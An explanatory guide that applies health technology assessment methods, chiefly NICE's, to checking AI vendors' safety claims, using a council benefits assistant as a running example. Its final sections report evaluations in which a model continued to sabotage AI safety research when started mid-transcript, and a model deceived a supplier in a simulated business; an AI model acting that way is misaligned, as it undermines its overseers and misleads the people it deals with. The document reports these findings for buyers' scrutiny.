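# How Buyers Can Check AI Developers' Safety Claims with the Methods of Health Technology Assessment

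## What health technology assessment is and what AI buyers are told about safety

Health systems use health technology assessment (HTA) to decide whether to adopt a technology, such as a drug, a scanner, an operation or a piece of software. An HTA is a structured review that compares the technology's benefits, harms and costs with those of current practice. According to *The HTA context*, an introduction from the Guidelines International Network (GIN), the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, first described the practice in 1976, and more than 30 countries now use it. *Suitability of the Current Health Technology Assessment* (Farah, Borget and colleagues, 2024) lists the nine domains of the standard European framework: the health problem and its current treatment, the technical description of the product, safety, clinical effectiveness, costs, ethics, organisation,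 patient and social aspects, and law. The paper also cites a systematic review in which only 9% of studies of AI medical devices evaluated safety.

A regulator decides whether a firm may sell a product for a stated purpose, while an HTA body asks whether a health service would do better with the product than with what it does now, generally after a regulator has allowed the product onto the market. The two can reach different answers about the same product. In October 2026 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the HTA body for England's National Health Service (NHS), published draft guidance on seven AI tools that help radiologists look for prostate cancer on MRI scans. All seven makers already had a product with a CE or UKCA mark, which shows that a medical device meets the legal requirements for sale in the UK. NICE concluded that hospitals could use five of the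 tools for two years while the makers gather more evidence, and that the other two need more research first, according to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*.

### One assessment, step by step

NICE (2025) describes its procedure for devices, diagnostics and digital products, including AI, in its HealthTech programme manual. The typical lengths below come from the manual, and most of the dates for the prostate tools come from NICE's project page.

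| Phase | Typical length | Who does the work | Prostate tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | About 10 weeks | NICE staff, after talking to clinicians, patients and companies | 19 January to 30 March |
| Assessment | 12 to 30 weeks | An external assessment group, or NICE staff | From 30 March |
| Recommendations | Varies | A committee, with comments from companies and the public | Committee planned for 15 July; draft guidance on 23 October |

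Scoping produces the scope, a written statement of the question the assessment will answer. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), the question concerns people having a first MRI scan for suspected prostate cancer that has not spread. The comparator, meaning what the health service would use if it did not adopt the product, is a qualified radiologist who reads the scan without AI. The choice of comparator matters because a tool might find nine cancers in ten and still add nothing to accuracy in a hospital whose radiologists do as well without it.

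NICE can write the assessment report itself, but when the evidence is extensive or complex it commissions an external assessment group, an independent and usually academic team. For the prostate tools it chose the York Health Economics Consortium. Holmes, McCool and colleagues (2026), in a protocol with the same title as the scope, planned to search seven databases and two trial registers, add any evidence the companies sent, and build their own economic model. The companies respond to NICE's requests for information and evidence rather than submitting a dossier of their own design. They may include unpublished studies, but NICE wants enough detail to judge whether those studies meet the standards of published ones. Once the external group has written its report, the companies have ten working days to point out factual errors.

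The committee then considers the report. Typically, up to ten experts, including clinicians, engineers and patients, answer the committee's questions and leave before it decides. Companies and other stakeholders have 15 working days to comment on the draft guidance. After the final draft, they can object only to a factual error or a breach of NICE's procedure, not to how the evidence was interpreted. The process takes longer than NICE expects. NICE had planned to issue the prostate draft on 11 August but issued it more than ten weeks late.

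NICE chooses one of three routes at the end of scoping, and how much a recommendation means depends on the route. The early-use route is for products with little evidence and little or no current use in the NHS that might meet a serious need. The committee asks whether the product has "plausible potential" to meet that need and offer value for money, and whether hospitals can manage the risks in the meantime. If so, it can allow use for a fixed period while the company collects the missing evidence. The routine-use route is for products with more evidence, including those that have completed an early-use period. The committee wants enough evidence of benefit and value to justify use across the NHS. NICE uses the existing-use route to compare similar products that hospitals already buy, largely to find out whether the more expensive ones are worth the extra money.

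The prostate tools went through the early-use route, so their review was lighter. Holmes and colleagues planned no formal assessment of the studies' risk of bias, because NICE does not require one on this route, but they said they would discuss any doubts about the main studies. One reviewer would screen the search results and a second would check a tenth of them. Because "recommended" can mean either a place in routine care or a trial period with conditions, a reader who learns that NICE has recommended an AI product, as in ICT&health's *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026), needs to know which route the product took.

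### NICE's record with digital and AI products

Most digital products have gone through NICE's lighter route, early-use assessment. In *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues (2026), all NICE staff, counted 236 digital technologies in 33 evaluations between 2010 and 2026. NICE handled 28 of the 33 evaluations (85%) this way. Of the 27 it had finished, 23 allowed early or routine access to at least some of the products. The most common gap that NICE classed as essential was in effectiveness data. In 15 of the 27 evaluations (56%), the studies lacked a comparison with usual care or did not follow patients for long enough.

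An outside count, *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence* by Leonard, Warttig and Gildea (2025) of the consultancy RTI Health Solutions, was less favourable. It found 16 NICE documents on products with AI in them, some still in development, and reported that 10 of the 16 confined the AI to research because the evidence was insufficient. The results differ partly because the two teams counted different things. Harmala and colleagues included smartphone apps and web platforms as well as AI, did their count a year later, and treated a topic as favourable if any product in it was recommended for use, even with conditions. By that rule the prostate assessment is favourable, although two of its seven tools are confined to research. A buyer can't work out from either count how many AI products have benefited patients.

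Effectiveness data are incomplete for AI software that flags possible polyps during a colonoscopy. In Hospital Healthcare Europe's *AI tools to help detect bowel cancer earlier show real promise*, Neil Hawkins, vice chair of the NICE committee, said there was clear evidence that the software helps doctors find more polyps, but that NICE needs further data on how far this prevents cancer. The urologist Prabhakar Rajan made the same distinction about the prostate tools in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, saying that a tool may do well at spotting abnormalities without evidence that patients fare better. Sellers of AI products often support safety claims in a similar way, with a test score, when the buyer wants to know what will happen to the people who use the product.

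### What AI buyers are told

Most buyers of AI are organisations other than health services, such as councils, government departments, schools, banks and ordinary businesses, and many of them have no regulator's verdict to start from. *Care and consideration* (2026), which the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote with NICE, described public bodies as working out their approach to AI with limited regulation or guidance for many of its uses. The study was about AI tools for internal work, so an HTA body such as NICE can also be an adopter of AI.

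Suppose a city council is considering buying an AI assistant to advise residents. The vendor is the company that sells the assistant, and the developer is the company that trained the AI model inside it. Sometimes one company is both, but a vendor often adds its own instructions, documents and filters to someone else's general-purpose model, which can be used for many tasks without being retrained for each. The developer's publications then describe the model, but residents will be talking to the vendor's product. The council may have a contract only with the vendor, which may know little more about the developer's tests than the public does.

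The most detailed claims are usually in the system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic, for example, publishes one with each major version of its model Claude. The developer chooses most of the tests, runs many of them itself and writes up the results without knowing how a particular council will use the model.

A safety framework is a developer's promise about its own conduct. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists severe dangers that the company will test its models for, such as help with making biological weapons, and the levels of ability at which it commits to stronger safeguards. The council can learn from this how the developer means to deal with catastrophic risks, but almost nothing about how often a resident will get wrong advice about a benefit claim.

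Certificates seem independent because an outside auditor issues them, but their value to a buyer depends on what the auditor examined. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies, division of responsibilities and procedure for reviewing risks. An auditor can issue a certificate under this standard without measuring the error rate of any product. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. A CE mark is more specific because it applies to a particular device with a stated purpose, but the two prostate tools that NICE held back for research also had CE marks.

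Buyers also receive sales material, which includes brochures, web pages, demonstrations and the vendor's answers in a tender. It is often the only material about the specific product on offer, and it may not have been checked by anyone outside the vendor. The prostate assessment is a good example of how to treat such material. NICE based its account of the tools partly on what the manufacturers had told it, and warned that it had not independently evaluated these descriptions. The hoped-for benefits were better accuracy, less delay for urgent cases, clearer reports and less time spent on each scan. Holmes and colleagues listed all four as questions in their protocol and undertook to look for evidence for each.

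### Why HTA is a useful model, and two limits

Like a drug company, an AI developer has the most to gain from a good result, knows the product best, and pays for much of the evidence. HTA bodies have long experience of using such evidence without taking it on trust. Some of their rules need no medical knowledge, and AI buyers could adopt them immediately. NICE tells its staff to choose outcomes that matter to the decision "rather than outcomes for which evidence is known to exist", so that the seller's choice of studies does not determine what is assessed. The external group looks for evidence that the company did not send. If a study tested an earlier version of the product, the assessors must discuss how far the result still applies, and a committee should not normally credit one product with another's results.

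The general practices of HTA carry over to AI more readily than its detailed rules. Farah and colleagues argued in 2024 that the standard HTA framework still needed adapting to AI. NICE has since made a modest allowance for software that changes quickly by letting its committees state a level of performance that later versions have to maintain. The tools in the prostate assessment were an easy case because their algorithms were fixed and a radiologist made the final decision.

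Two limits apply from the start. The first is that our council has less bargaining power than NICE. A company cannot remove its product from a NICE assessment simply by asking, and it risks a worse recommendation if it doesn't answer NICE's requests. A good recommendation can also lead to large sales. The National HealthTech Access Programme will cover a small selection of products, and its first topics include AI tools that read tissue samples for breast and prostate cancer. NICE says that under the programme the NHS will pay for technologies and make them available throughout the service, as it does with medicines. Our council has only one contract to offer. If it asks for unpublished test results, the vendor can refuse and sell to another council, and the developer may never hear of the request.

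The other limit is that NICE's committees treat cost-effectiveness as their primary consideration. They generally regard a product as good value if it costs less than £20,000 for each extra quality-adjusted life year, a year of life in full health. They can even accept a product that does patients less good than current care if it saves enough money. That is a reasonable way to run a health budget, but a low price doesn't make an assistant's advice to residents more accurate or a safety claim true. The council should therefore settle what the evidence supports before it looks at the price, and consider cost only when it decides whether to buy.

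## Turning a safety claim into a question that can be tested

Our council wants an assistant to answer residents' questions about benefits. It expects the assistant to give 40,000 answers a month, which no adviser will check before residents read them. The vendor says that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers. If so, residents will get fewer than 40 seriously wrong answers a month. The council can't test the claim yet, because the vendor hasn't explained what it counts as a serious error, which questions the claim covers or which version of the product it measured. The vendor also hasn't said how often the advisers who answer these questions now make serious errors.

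NICE defines the population, intervention, comparator and outcomes in its scope. An AI buyer can define the same four things.

The population is the group of people for whom NICE is evaluating the technology. NICE defines it as precisely as it can and identifies any subgroups for whom the technology might work differently. An AI buyer has to describe the requests as well as the people, because the same resident may ask when the benefits office opens and whether a new job will end her housing benefit. If most enquiries are about opening hours, an assistant can have a low overall error rate and still often get entitlement questions wrong. The council therefore wants separate results for entitlement questions and for residents who write in languages other than English.

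The intervention is the product under assessment. NICE can specify who will use it, in what setting, with which components, and what staff will do with the information it produces. For AI, the intervention is the system-in-use, which is a specific version of the model together with its instructions, data sources, filters, connected tools and human checks, as the buyer will run it. The comparator is current practice, which for the council mostly means its advisers.

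Outcomes need a definition and a threshold. The council defines a serious error as an answer that would lead a resident to lose money or a legal entitlement, such as a wrong deadline for an appeal. A wrong opening time doesn't count. The council uses the vendor's own figure, 1 in 1,000, as its threshold. NICE consults patients and staff on which outcomes matter most, and a council could likewise ask its advisers and residents.

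The definition must also specify what to count. According to Aigazine, OpenAI reported that 0.8% of the claims in GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers were incorrect and that 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. An answer usually contains many claims, any of which could be wrong. A seller could quote either figure for the same model, although the second is about seven times the first. The council counts answers with errors, rather than individual incorrect claims, because residents act on whole answers.

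### Describing the system-in-use

*Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for describing an AI product. Hill, Pulsford and colleagues work for the NICE Decision Support Unit, a university research group that NICE funds to advise it on methods, though it doesn't have to follow the advice. Under their proposal, manufacturers would specify eight components. The last column of the table applies each one to the council.

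| Component | What it is | What the council should record |
|---|---|---|
| Core model | The general-purpose model that writes the answers | The developer, the model's name and its exact version |
| Orchestration | Software that coordinates the model, its instructions, rules and tools | When the assistant asks a follow-up question or hands over to an adviser |
| Retrieval | A search that fetches documents while the system is answering | Which benefit rules it searches, and who keeps them up to date |
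| Prompt templates | Standing instructions and examples that go to the model with each enquiry | The text, or at least a dated summary |
| Filters | Controls that block or limit unsafe answers | The topics on which the assistant must refuse to answer |
| Human oversight | The points at which people check or overrule the system | No check before residents read an answer; an adviser available on request |
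| Intended users | The people who will operate it | Residents, including those who are not fluent in English |
| Integration | Connections to records and other software | Whether the assistant can read or change a resident's claim |

Hill and colleagues illustrate the need for this detail with an AI assistant that writes up medical consultations. In one hospital, it drafts notes that a clinician must review, edit and sign, and it has no direct effect on orders or referrals. In another, the same system fills in fields in the patient's record, suggests follow-up and sets off further steps unless someone overrides it. The first hospital is protected as long as clinicians read the drafts properly, but a mistake in the second takes effect unless someone notices it in time. A study from the first hospital would therefore be a poor guide to safety in the second.

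The same could happen in a council. If advisers who know the benefit rules edited the assistant's drafts before sending them, they could catch a rule it had got wrong. Our council plans to let residents read the answers directly, so it would learn little about the errors that reach residents from the results of a council that uses the product for drafting.

A specification should also state what the product is not for. Hill and colleagues suggest that sponsors list the tasks outside the assessed use and describe the safeguards that prevent those uses. The council might rule out immigration advice, for example, even though the underlying model will generate an answer to almost any question.

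Sellers often leave out basic facts. Hill and colleagues cite a survey of generative AI products in development for health care, many of which came without the name of the model or algorithm behind them. They also rank mandatory specifications among the hardest of their 12 recommendations for NICE to introduce. A single buyer can start more modestly, by putting the table in its tender and asking each vendor to complete it. The council should record whatever a vendor can't answer, because it can't be sure a test result applies to its own system without knowing what the system consists of.

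### Choosing the comparator

Suppose the latest version of another assistant gives 10 seriously wrong answers in every 10,000. Its previous version gave 40, a rival product gives 12, and experienced advisers give 5. The vendor can truthfully advertise a 75% cut in serious errors and a better record than its rival. But a resident who uses the assistant instead of speaking to an adviser is twice as likely to get a seriously wrong answer.

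Each of these comparisons is useful for a different decision. A buyer that already runs the product needs the comparison with the previous version to decide whether to accept an update. The comparison with the rival helps a buyer that has decided to get an assistant and only has to choose which one. If the council were replacing a simple chatbot with scripted answers, that chatbot would be the comparator. Our council is deciding whether to move enquiries away from its advisers, so it needs to know how well the advisers handle them.

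That comparison must also take account of problems with the current service. NICE wants a scope to describe the problems with current care, such as delays and unequal access, and it accepts "no activity" as a comparator where nothing is done at present. Some residents may wait weeks for an adviser or give up on the phone queue. Without the assistant they would get advice late or not at all, so they might be better off with it even if it makes more errors than an adviser. The council should find out how many residents this applies to before it chooses a single comparator.

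Current practice may also already include AI. Citing a Canadian report, Hill and colleagues note that some clinicians use general-purpose AI tools without their employer's approval. They argue that a health service in this position is often choosing between leaving such use to individuals and overseeing it properly. Council advisers may well be using AI without approval too, and the council should ask them.

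Hill and colleagues also complain that studies often compare an algorithm with another algorithm, or test it on old records that don't reflect how a service works. Their example is a tool that ranks patients by urgency. The useful comparison is with a clinical team working under its usual staffing and time pressure, which is harder to arrange than a test on old records. The council has a similar problem because it has probably never measured its advisers' error rate. It could ask benefits specialists to mark a sample of the advisers' past replies, using the same definition of a serious error it will use for the assistant.

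### From a test score to harm

A surrogate outcome is a measure that stands in for the harm or benefit the buyer cares about, as the polyp count does for cancers prevented. For a council, most of the figures in a system card are also surrogates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from October, has sections on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), answers to health questions, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. These sections don't report how many residents lost money, which is the harm the council cares about.

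The choice of surrogate can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

A buyer who looked only at right answers would choose o4-mini, which was two points ahead. It was also wrong nearly three times as often, because it guessed when the other model declined to answer. For benefits advice a refusal is usually safer than a wrong answer, but it leaves the enquiry for an adviser to handle. If the council's assistant declined 52% of its enquiries, advisers would have to deal with 20,800 a month. SimpleQA has little to do with benefits, so the council shouldn't expect that exact rate, but it should count refusals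 as well as serious errors.

NICE allows measures of how well a product performs a task, but counts them in estimates of value only to the extent that they predict effects on patients or resources. Hill and colleagues set out four steps for linking a measure to those effects, and a council can follow them without medical knowledge.

1. Define the intermediate measure exactly. For the council this is the share of answers to real enquiries that contain a serious error, which a general benchmark doesn't measure.
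2. Find evidence of what happens next. Some residents will act on a wrong answer, while others will check it with an adviser or ignore it.
3. Work out what the final harm amounts to, such as the money or entitlements that residents lose.
4. Carry the uncertainty through every step.

Suppose the assistant makes 40 serious errors a month, and the council believes that between a fifth and four-fifths of the residents affected will act on them. The council would then estimate that 8 to 32 residents are harmed each month. That range is wide even though it assumes a known error rate, which most buyers won't have. Statisticians can estimate how well a surrogate predicts the final outcome when several studies have measured both. Without such studies, a vendor who presents a benchmark score as proof of safety is asking the buyer to assume that the score predicts harm.

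### How much evidence the risk calls for

Demanding the same evidence for a tool that plans staff rotas as for one that advises people on their income would be wasteful. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), last updated in 2022, sorts products into three tiers by purpose and risk, and sets 21 standards for the evidence and information companies should provide. The council examples in this table are analogies, because NICE wrote the standards for health and social care.

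| Tier | Purpose | Health example | Council example | Standards that can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saving money or staff time, with no measurable effect on individual patients' health | Electronic prescribing without advice on particular patients | Planning staff rotas | 17 |
| B | Communication, health diaries and general information | An app that encourages good sleep habits | Explaining in general terms who can claim a benefit | 20 |
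| C | Informing or guiding a person's care, diagnosis or treatment | Software that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat | Telling a resident how a new job affects her claim | 21 |

Only tier C products have to meet the standard requiring evidence of effectiveness. Within that tier, a study of accuracy or usefulness in practice may be enough for a product that only records data for staff to review later. For a product that treats a condition, NICE wants at least one high-quality study in which researchers introduce the product and measure its effect, preferably a randomised trial. NICE also accepts less uncertainty about performance where a failure could lead to death or lasting disability.

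In every tier, NICE wants evidence from real use that the product can achieve the promised benefits. For AI, this may include running the product "in silent mode", so that it processes local data while staff make their decisions without it. A council could do this by giving the assistant real enquiries and keeping its answers from residents while advisers reply as usual.

A vendor has an incentive to describe its product as belonging in a lower tier. Our vendor might call the assistant a source of general information, which would put it in the council's equivalent of tier B. But NICE defines a product's purpose by how people are likely to use it as well as by what the manufacturer intends. Residents will ask about their own rent, wages and children, so the council should treat the assistant as tier C and ask for evidence of effectiveness.

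Other countries also ask for more evidence as the risk rises. *Evaluation framework for health professionals' digital health and AI technologies* (van Kessel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), which received funding from the diagnostics company Roche, compared the rules in six countries. Low-risk tools typically needed only tests of usability and performance, while tools for diagnosis or clinical decisions needed evidence of how well they worked compared with an alternative. France has a fourth tier for products that can make decisions with little human involvement. An assistant that submitted or changed a resident's claim by itself would belong in that tier.

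The tiers help a buyer decide what kinds of study to request, but they don't specify how many serious errors are acceptable. NICE warns that meeting the standards doesn't mean it has assessed or endorsed the product, so a buyer shouldn't treat a vendor's claim to meet them as a judgment by NICE.

### Rewriting real claims

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). To test such a claim, a hospital would need to know which errors count as severe and what the 100,000 refers to. If a company counted words, one severe error in every 400 summaries of 300 words each would be within the advertised rate. A hospital could instead ask whether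 fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the current version's summaries of its inpatients' records contain an error that two clinicians, checking against the full record, think could change a patient's treatment. It could also ask whether such errors are less common than in the summaries its staff write.

The Texas attorney general concluded that Pieces's accuracy claims "were likely inaccurate", HIPAA Journal reported. Pieces denied wrongdoing, Fox reported in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. The settlement required Pieces to define its accuracy measures and explain how it calculated them, or hire an independent auditor. Buyers can ask for the same explanation before they sign a contract.

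VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant cut hallucinations by 26.8%, but a relative reduction doesn't show how often the model still hallucinates. The figure would fit a fall from 10% of answers to 7.3%, or from 0.1% to 0.07%. A school considering the model for homework help would need the actual rates on the kind of questions its pupils ask. It could ask: when our pupils ask about the history syllabus, does GPT-5.3 Instant state something false in fewer than 1 in 100 answers, and how does our current model do on the same questions?

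By May 2026 OpenAI was already replacing that model with GPT-5.5 Instant. Nicolas (2026), in *ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI said hallucinations had fallen markedly in its internal tests. A bank can't tell from this whether the tests included anything like its customers' questions, or its own documents and filters. It could ask whether, with those documents and filters in place, GPT-5.5 Instant misstates a loan charge in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to customers, and whether its call-centre staff do better. The thresholds in these three questions are only examples, and each buyer has to choose its own according to the harm an error would do.

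Some claims can't be rewritten as a testable question because they don't specify an outcome to measure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* calls the model "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* repeats the phrase. "Aligned" means roughly that a model does what its developers and users intend. That could cover obeying a user's restrictions, admitting mistakes or refusing to help a criminal, and the best model on one of these might not be the best on another. A buyer that chose the outcome itself would be testing its own claim rather than OpenAI's, so it would do better to ask OpenAI which behaviour the company means. OpenAI's October system card for Sol and Luna has separate sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, and a buyer could write a testable question about either.

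### The council's question and the vendor's evidence

The council can now write its own question in two parts. Does the current version of the assistant, set up as the council will run it, make a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to residents' questions about benefits, in whatever language they ask? Does it make fewer serious errors than the council's advisers do on the same enquiries?

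With the question settled, the council turns to the vendor's evidence, which is a single in-house test.

| Part of the scope | What the council wants to know about | What the vendor tested |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Residents' real benefits enquiries, in any language | 2,000 prompts in English that the vendor wrote itself |
| Intervention | The current version, as the council will run it | The previous version of the model |
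| Comparator | The council's advisers | Nothing |
| Outcome | Serious errors, as judged by benefits specialists | Serious errors, as judged by another AI model |

To produce the 2,000 prompts, the vendor wrote 100 question templates, leaving details such as age or income blank, and filled in each one 20 different ways. It found no serious errors in the answers. That looks even better than the rate it advertises, although 20 variants of one question are a weaker test than 20 different questions.

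## Gathering the evidence and finding what is missing

The vendor has shown the council one test, with no serious errors in 2,000 answers, but the council doesn't know whether the vendor ran others. Suppose the assistant makes a serious error in 1 answer in 1,000, just missing the council's threshold. Even if all 2,000 prompts were unrelated, a single test would have about a 14% chance of showing no errors. A vendor that ran five such tests on different prompts and published only the best would have a clean result to show about 52% of the time, without misstating any figure in its brochure.

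Selective reporting means publishing the favourable results and leaving out the rest. Even an honest team may drop a test because it thinks the test was badly designed, and it is more likely to think so when the result is bad.

HTA bodies guard against this by looking for evidence themselves, and NICE does so in every assessment. The York group's plan for the prostate tools included searching trial registers, where researchers list trials that they may never publish. An assessor can compare a register with the published papers to see which trials are missing. AI has no widely used register of safety tests, so a buyer has to ask the seller for a list of the tests.

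### NICE's rules for company material

NICE can send a company a request for information during scoping, largely to find out whether its product belongs in the assessment. It sends an evidence request only after publishing the scope, so the company has to answer a question that NICE has already fixed. During the assessment, NICE may be unable to consider material it did not request. Once there is draft guidance, it accepts new evidence only if the committee asks for it or NICE agrees in writing. Companies must still report significant new information as soon as possible.

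Wherever possible, the assessors appraise an unpublished study with the checklist they would use for a published one, so a company gains nothing by leaving a weak study unpublished. A company that submits an economic model must supply a working copy in standard software such as Excel or R, with full access to the code, or the assessors may exclude the model. With a working copy, they can change an assumption and see how the result changes. For an AI buyer, the nearest equivalent is a safety test that comes with its prompts and scoring instructions.

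NICE lets a company's silence count against its product. It also expects its reviewers to flag any outcome in the scope for which they found no suitable data and, when possible, to describe ongoing studies that might fill the gap. The council can do this by listing each part of its scope beside the evidence it has found. Where the vendor didn't reply, the entry should read "asked, no answer". Otherwise, councillors could easily mistake a lack of evidence about residents who don't write in English for a lack of problems.

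### The evidence request

The council should put its request in the tender, so that every bidder answers the same questions by the same date.

| Ask for | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Exact version | The model's name and version, the date of the test, the standing instructions and filters, and whether another model ever answers instead |
| Prompts | All of them, or a random sample that the council picks, and who wrote them |
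| Scoring rules | The definition of an error, the instructions to graders, and the name and version of any AI model that graded the answers |
| Number of attempts | How often the vendor ran each prompt and the whole test, and which run it is reporting |
| Failed and abandoned tests | A dated list of every safety test the vendor started on the product, with the result or the reason for stopping |
| Outside reports | The full text, including what the evaluators could not examine |
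| Known incidents | Serious errors, complaints and legal claims, with dates and what the vendor changed afterwards |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows why the exact version matters. The two are configurations of one model, which Anthropic has since updated. Fable 5 was for general use, with extra safeguards, while only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. In test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96% of the time in Anthropic's own app. Through the API, the interface other companies use to build their products, the figure was 58%. Anthropic ran the API test without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company can give the model. The margins of error were wide, at 6 and 14 percentage points, but the gap between the two results was wider. Anthropic encourages companies that use the API to add comparable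 safeguards. If our vendor used this model and hadn't done so, the council could learn little about the vendor's product from the 96% figure.

A model's name may not fully identify what was tested. When Fable 5's filters detected certain sensitive topics, Anthropic's app passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, so a score for Fable 5 could be partly a score for Opus 4.8. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer. This may be reasonable, and OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the difference could matter, but a buyer of Pro should ask which results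 came from Pro itself.

How much a large number of test results can show depends on how they were scored and how many came from repeating the same prompts. In one test of coding requests, Anthropic got 1,220 results by running 122 prompts ten times each. It also used a newer version of the AI model that graded the answers, and warned that scores might differ slightly from those in earlier cards. A reader needs to know about both the repeated prompts and the new grader before comparing the score with last year's.

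The list of failed and abandoned tests will probably be the hardest to obtain. The council can't be sure that the list is complete, but it can ask a named manager to sign it, which makes a deliberate omission riskier than leaving a bad result out of a brochure. The vendor may not know what the developer did, in which case the council should ask it to forward the questions to the developer.

### Looking beyond the vendor

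Government institutes test some models before release. For example, the UK AI Security Institute examined Mythos 5, and Anthropic included the institute's conclusions in the system card. Buyers should also check the institute's website, because a developer may quote only part of a longer report.

Independent evaluators sometimes find behaviour that a developer's standard tests would miss. Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business, and the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting lower prices. That is a reason for caution in letting the model negotiate, but it is little evidence about how the model would advise people on benefits. Meridian Labs and the UK institute used Petri, a free testing tool, to put models from several developers through the same 173 starting scenarios. This makes it easier to compare developers, although Petri simulates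 the users and tools.

Academic tests can be closer to the buyer's own question. *State of AI in Norway*, launched in August 2026 by the Norwegian research institute Simula, tested 21 models with a simulated user who kept rephrasing and insisting. Some scenarios involved NAV, Norway's welfare agency. Under this pressure, even the strongest model with downloadable weights produced a critical failure in about one in five responses. Our council would have to allow for differences in language and benefit rules, and for the tested models' lack of the safeguards that a finished product usually has. But its residents will also push back when they don't like an answer, and the vendor's 2,000 prompts may not test for that.

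Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reports of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to test for. They can't supply an error rate, because nobody knows how many people used each product without trouble or how many incidents went unreported. Court papers are another source. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. An allegation doesn't establish what happened, but a lawsuit or settlement can bring out details that a company wouldn't volunteer. The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies, for instance, dealt with how the company calculated its error rate.

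The council should also ask other councils that have used the assistant, especially any that stopped using it, because the vendor is unlikely to offer those as references.

### What reviewers found in developers' documents

In *From Claims to Compliance* (2026), Mahule used a three-point scale to rate the support for 412 claims about safety, alignment and test results. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project.

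| Rating | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

Safety claims were more often unsubstantiated than well supported. The overall figure of 38.1% has an uncertainty range of 33.5% to 42.8%. The ratings measure how well a document backs up its claims, so an unsubstantiated claim may still be true. A buyer can't apply these percentages to a particular vendor, because its documents may be much better or worse than a typical card on Hugging Face.

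Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, applied a stricter standard by asking whether an outsider could validate each claim using only what the developer released with it. Of 61 claims from 12 developers, only about 13 (21%) were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to what an outsider would need. The council addressed the wording in its scope, and its evidence request is meant to address the rest.

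*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger sample of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure examined, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so a buyer has no second figure to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in settings could explain many of these disagreements without anyone having misreported a score.

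#### A reassuring summary

The reviews above count gaps in documents, while Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also looks at how a developer presents bad results. Simula compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, although Anthropic gave more information than the other two companies about rival models and test questions that had leaked into training data. Simula's most serious criticism, which the card only partly supports, was that Anthropic had reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

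Simula's main example is sabotage of AI safety research. In the executive summary, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with two earlier models, describing its behaviour as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview". The summary didn't mention a UK AI Security Institute finding, reported about 130 pages into the card, that Mythos 5 actively continued to compromise safety research 14% of the time, against 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. Simula is right that someone who read only the summary would have missed this.

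But Simula's own news summary, which describes Mythos 5 as about seven times more likely to compromise safety research than older versions, leaves out an important condition. The 14% comes from tests in which the institute started the model partway through a transcript where it was already compromising the research. Without that start, Mythos 5 never did so. The institute called the increase noteworthy but was unsure what it meant for ordinary use. A buyer would have underestimated the problem from Anthropic's summary alone and probably overestimated it from Simula's.

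The other two examples are less clear. Anthropic did acknowledge in its summary that responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and said that new instructions in its app had largely fixed the problem. But instructions in the app do little for a buyer whose vendor uses the API. Simula also reported weaker defences against prompt injection, while Anthropic's summary highlighted the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark. Both could be right, because the card has separate results for coding, computer use and web browsing. A buyer should look for the result from the setting closest to its own product.

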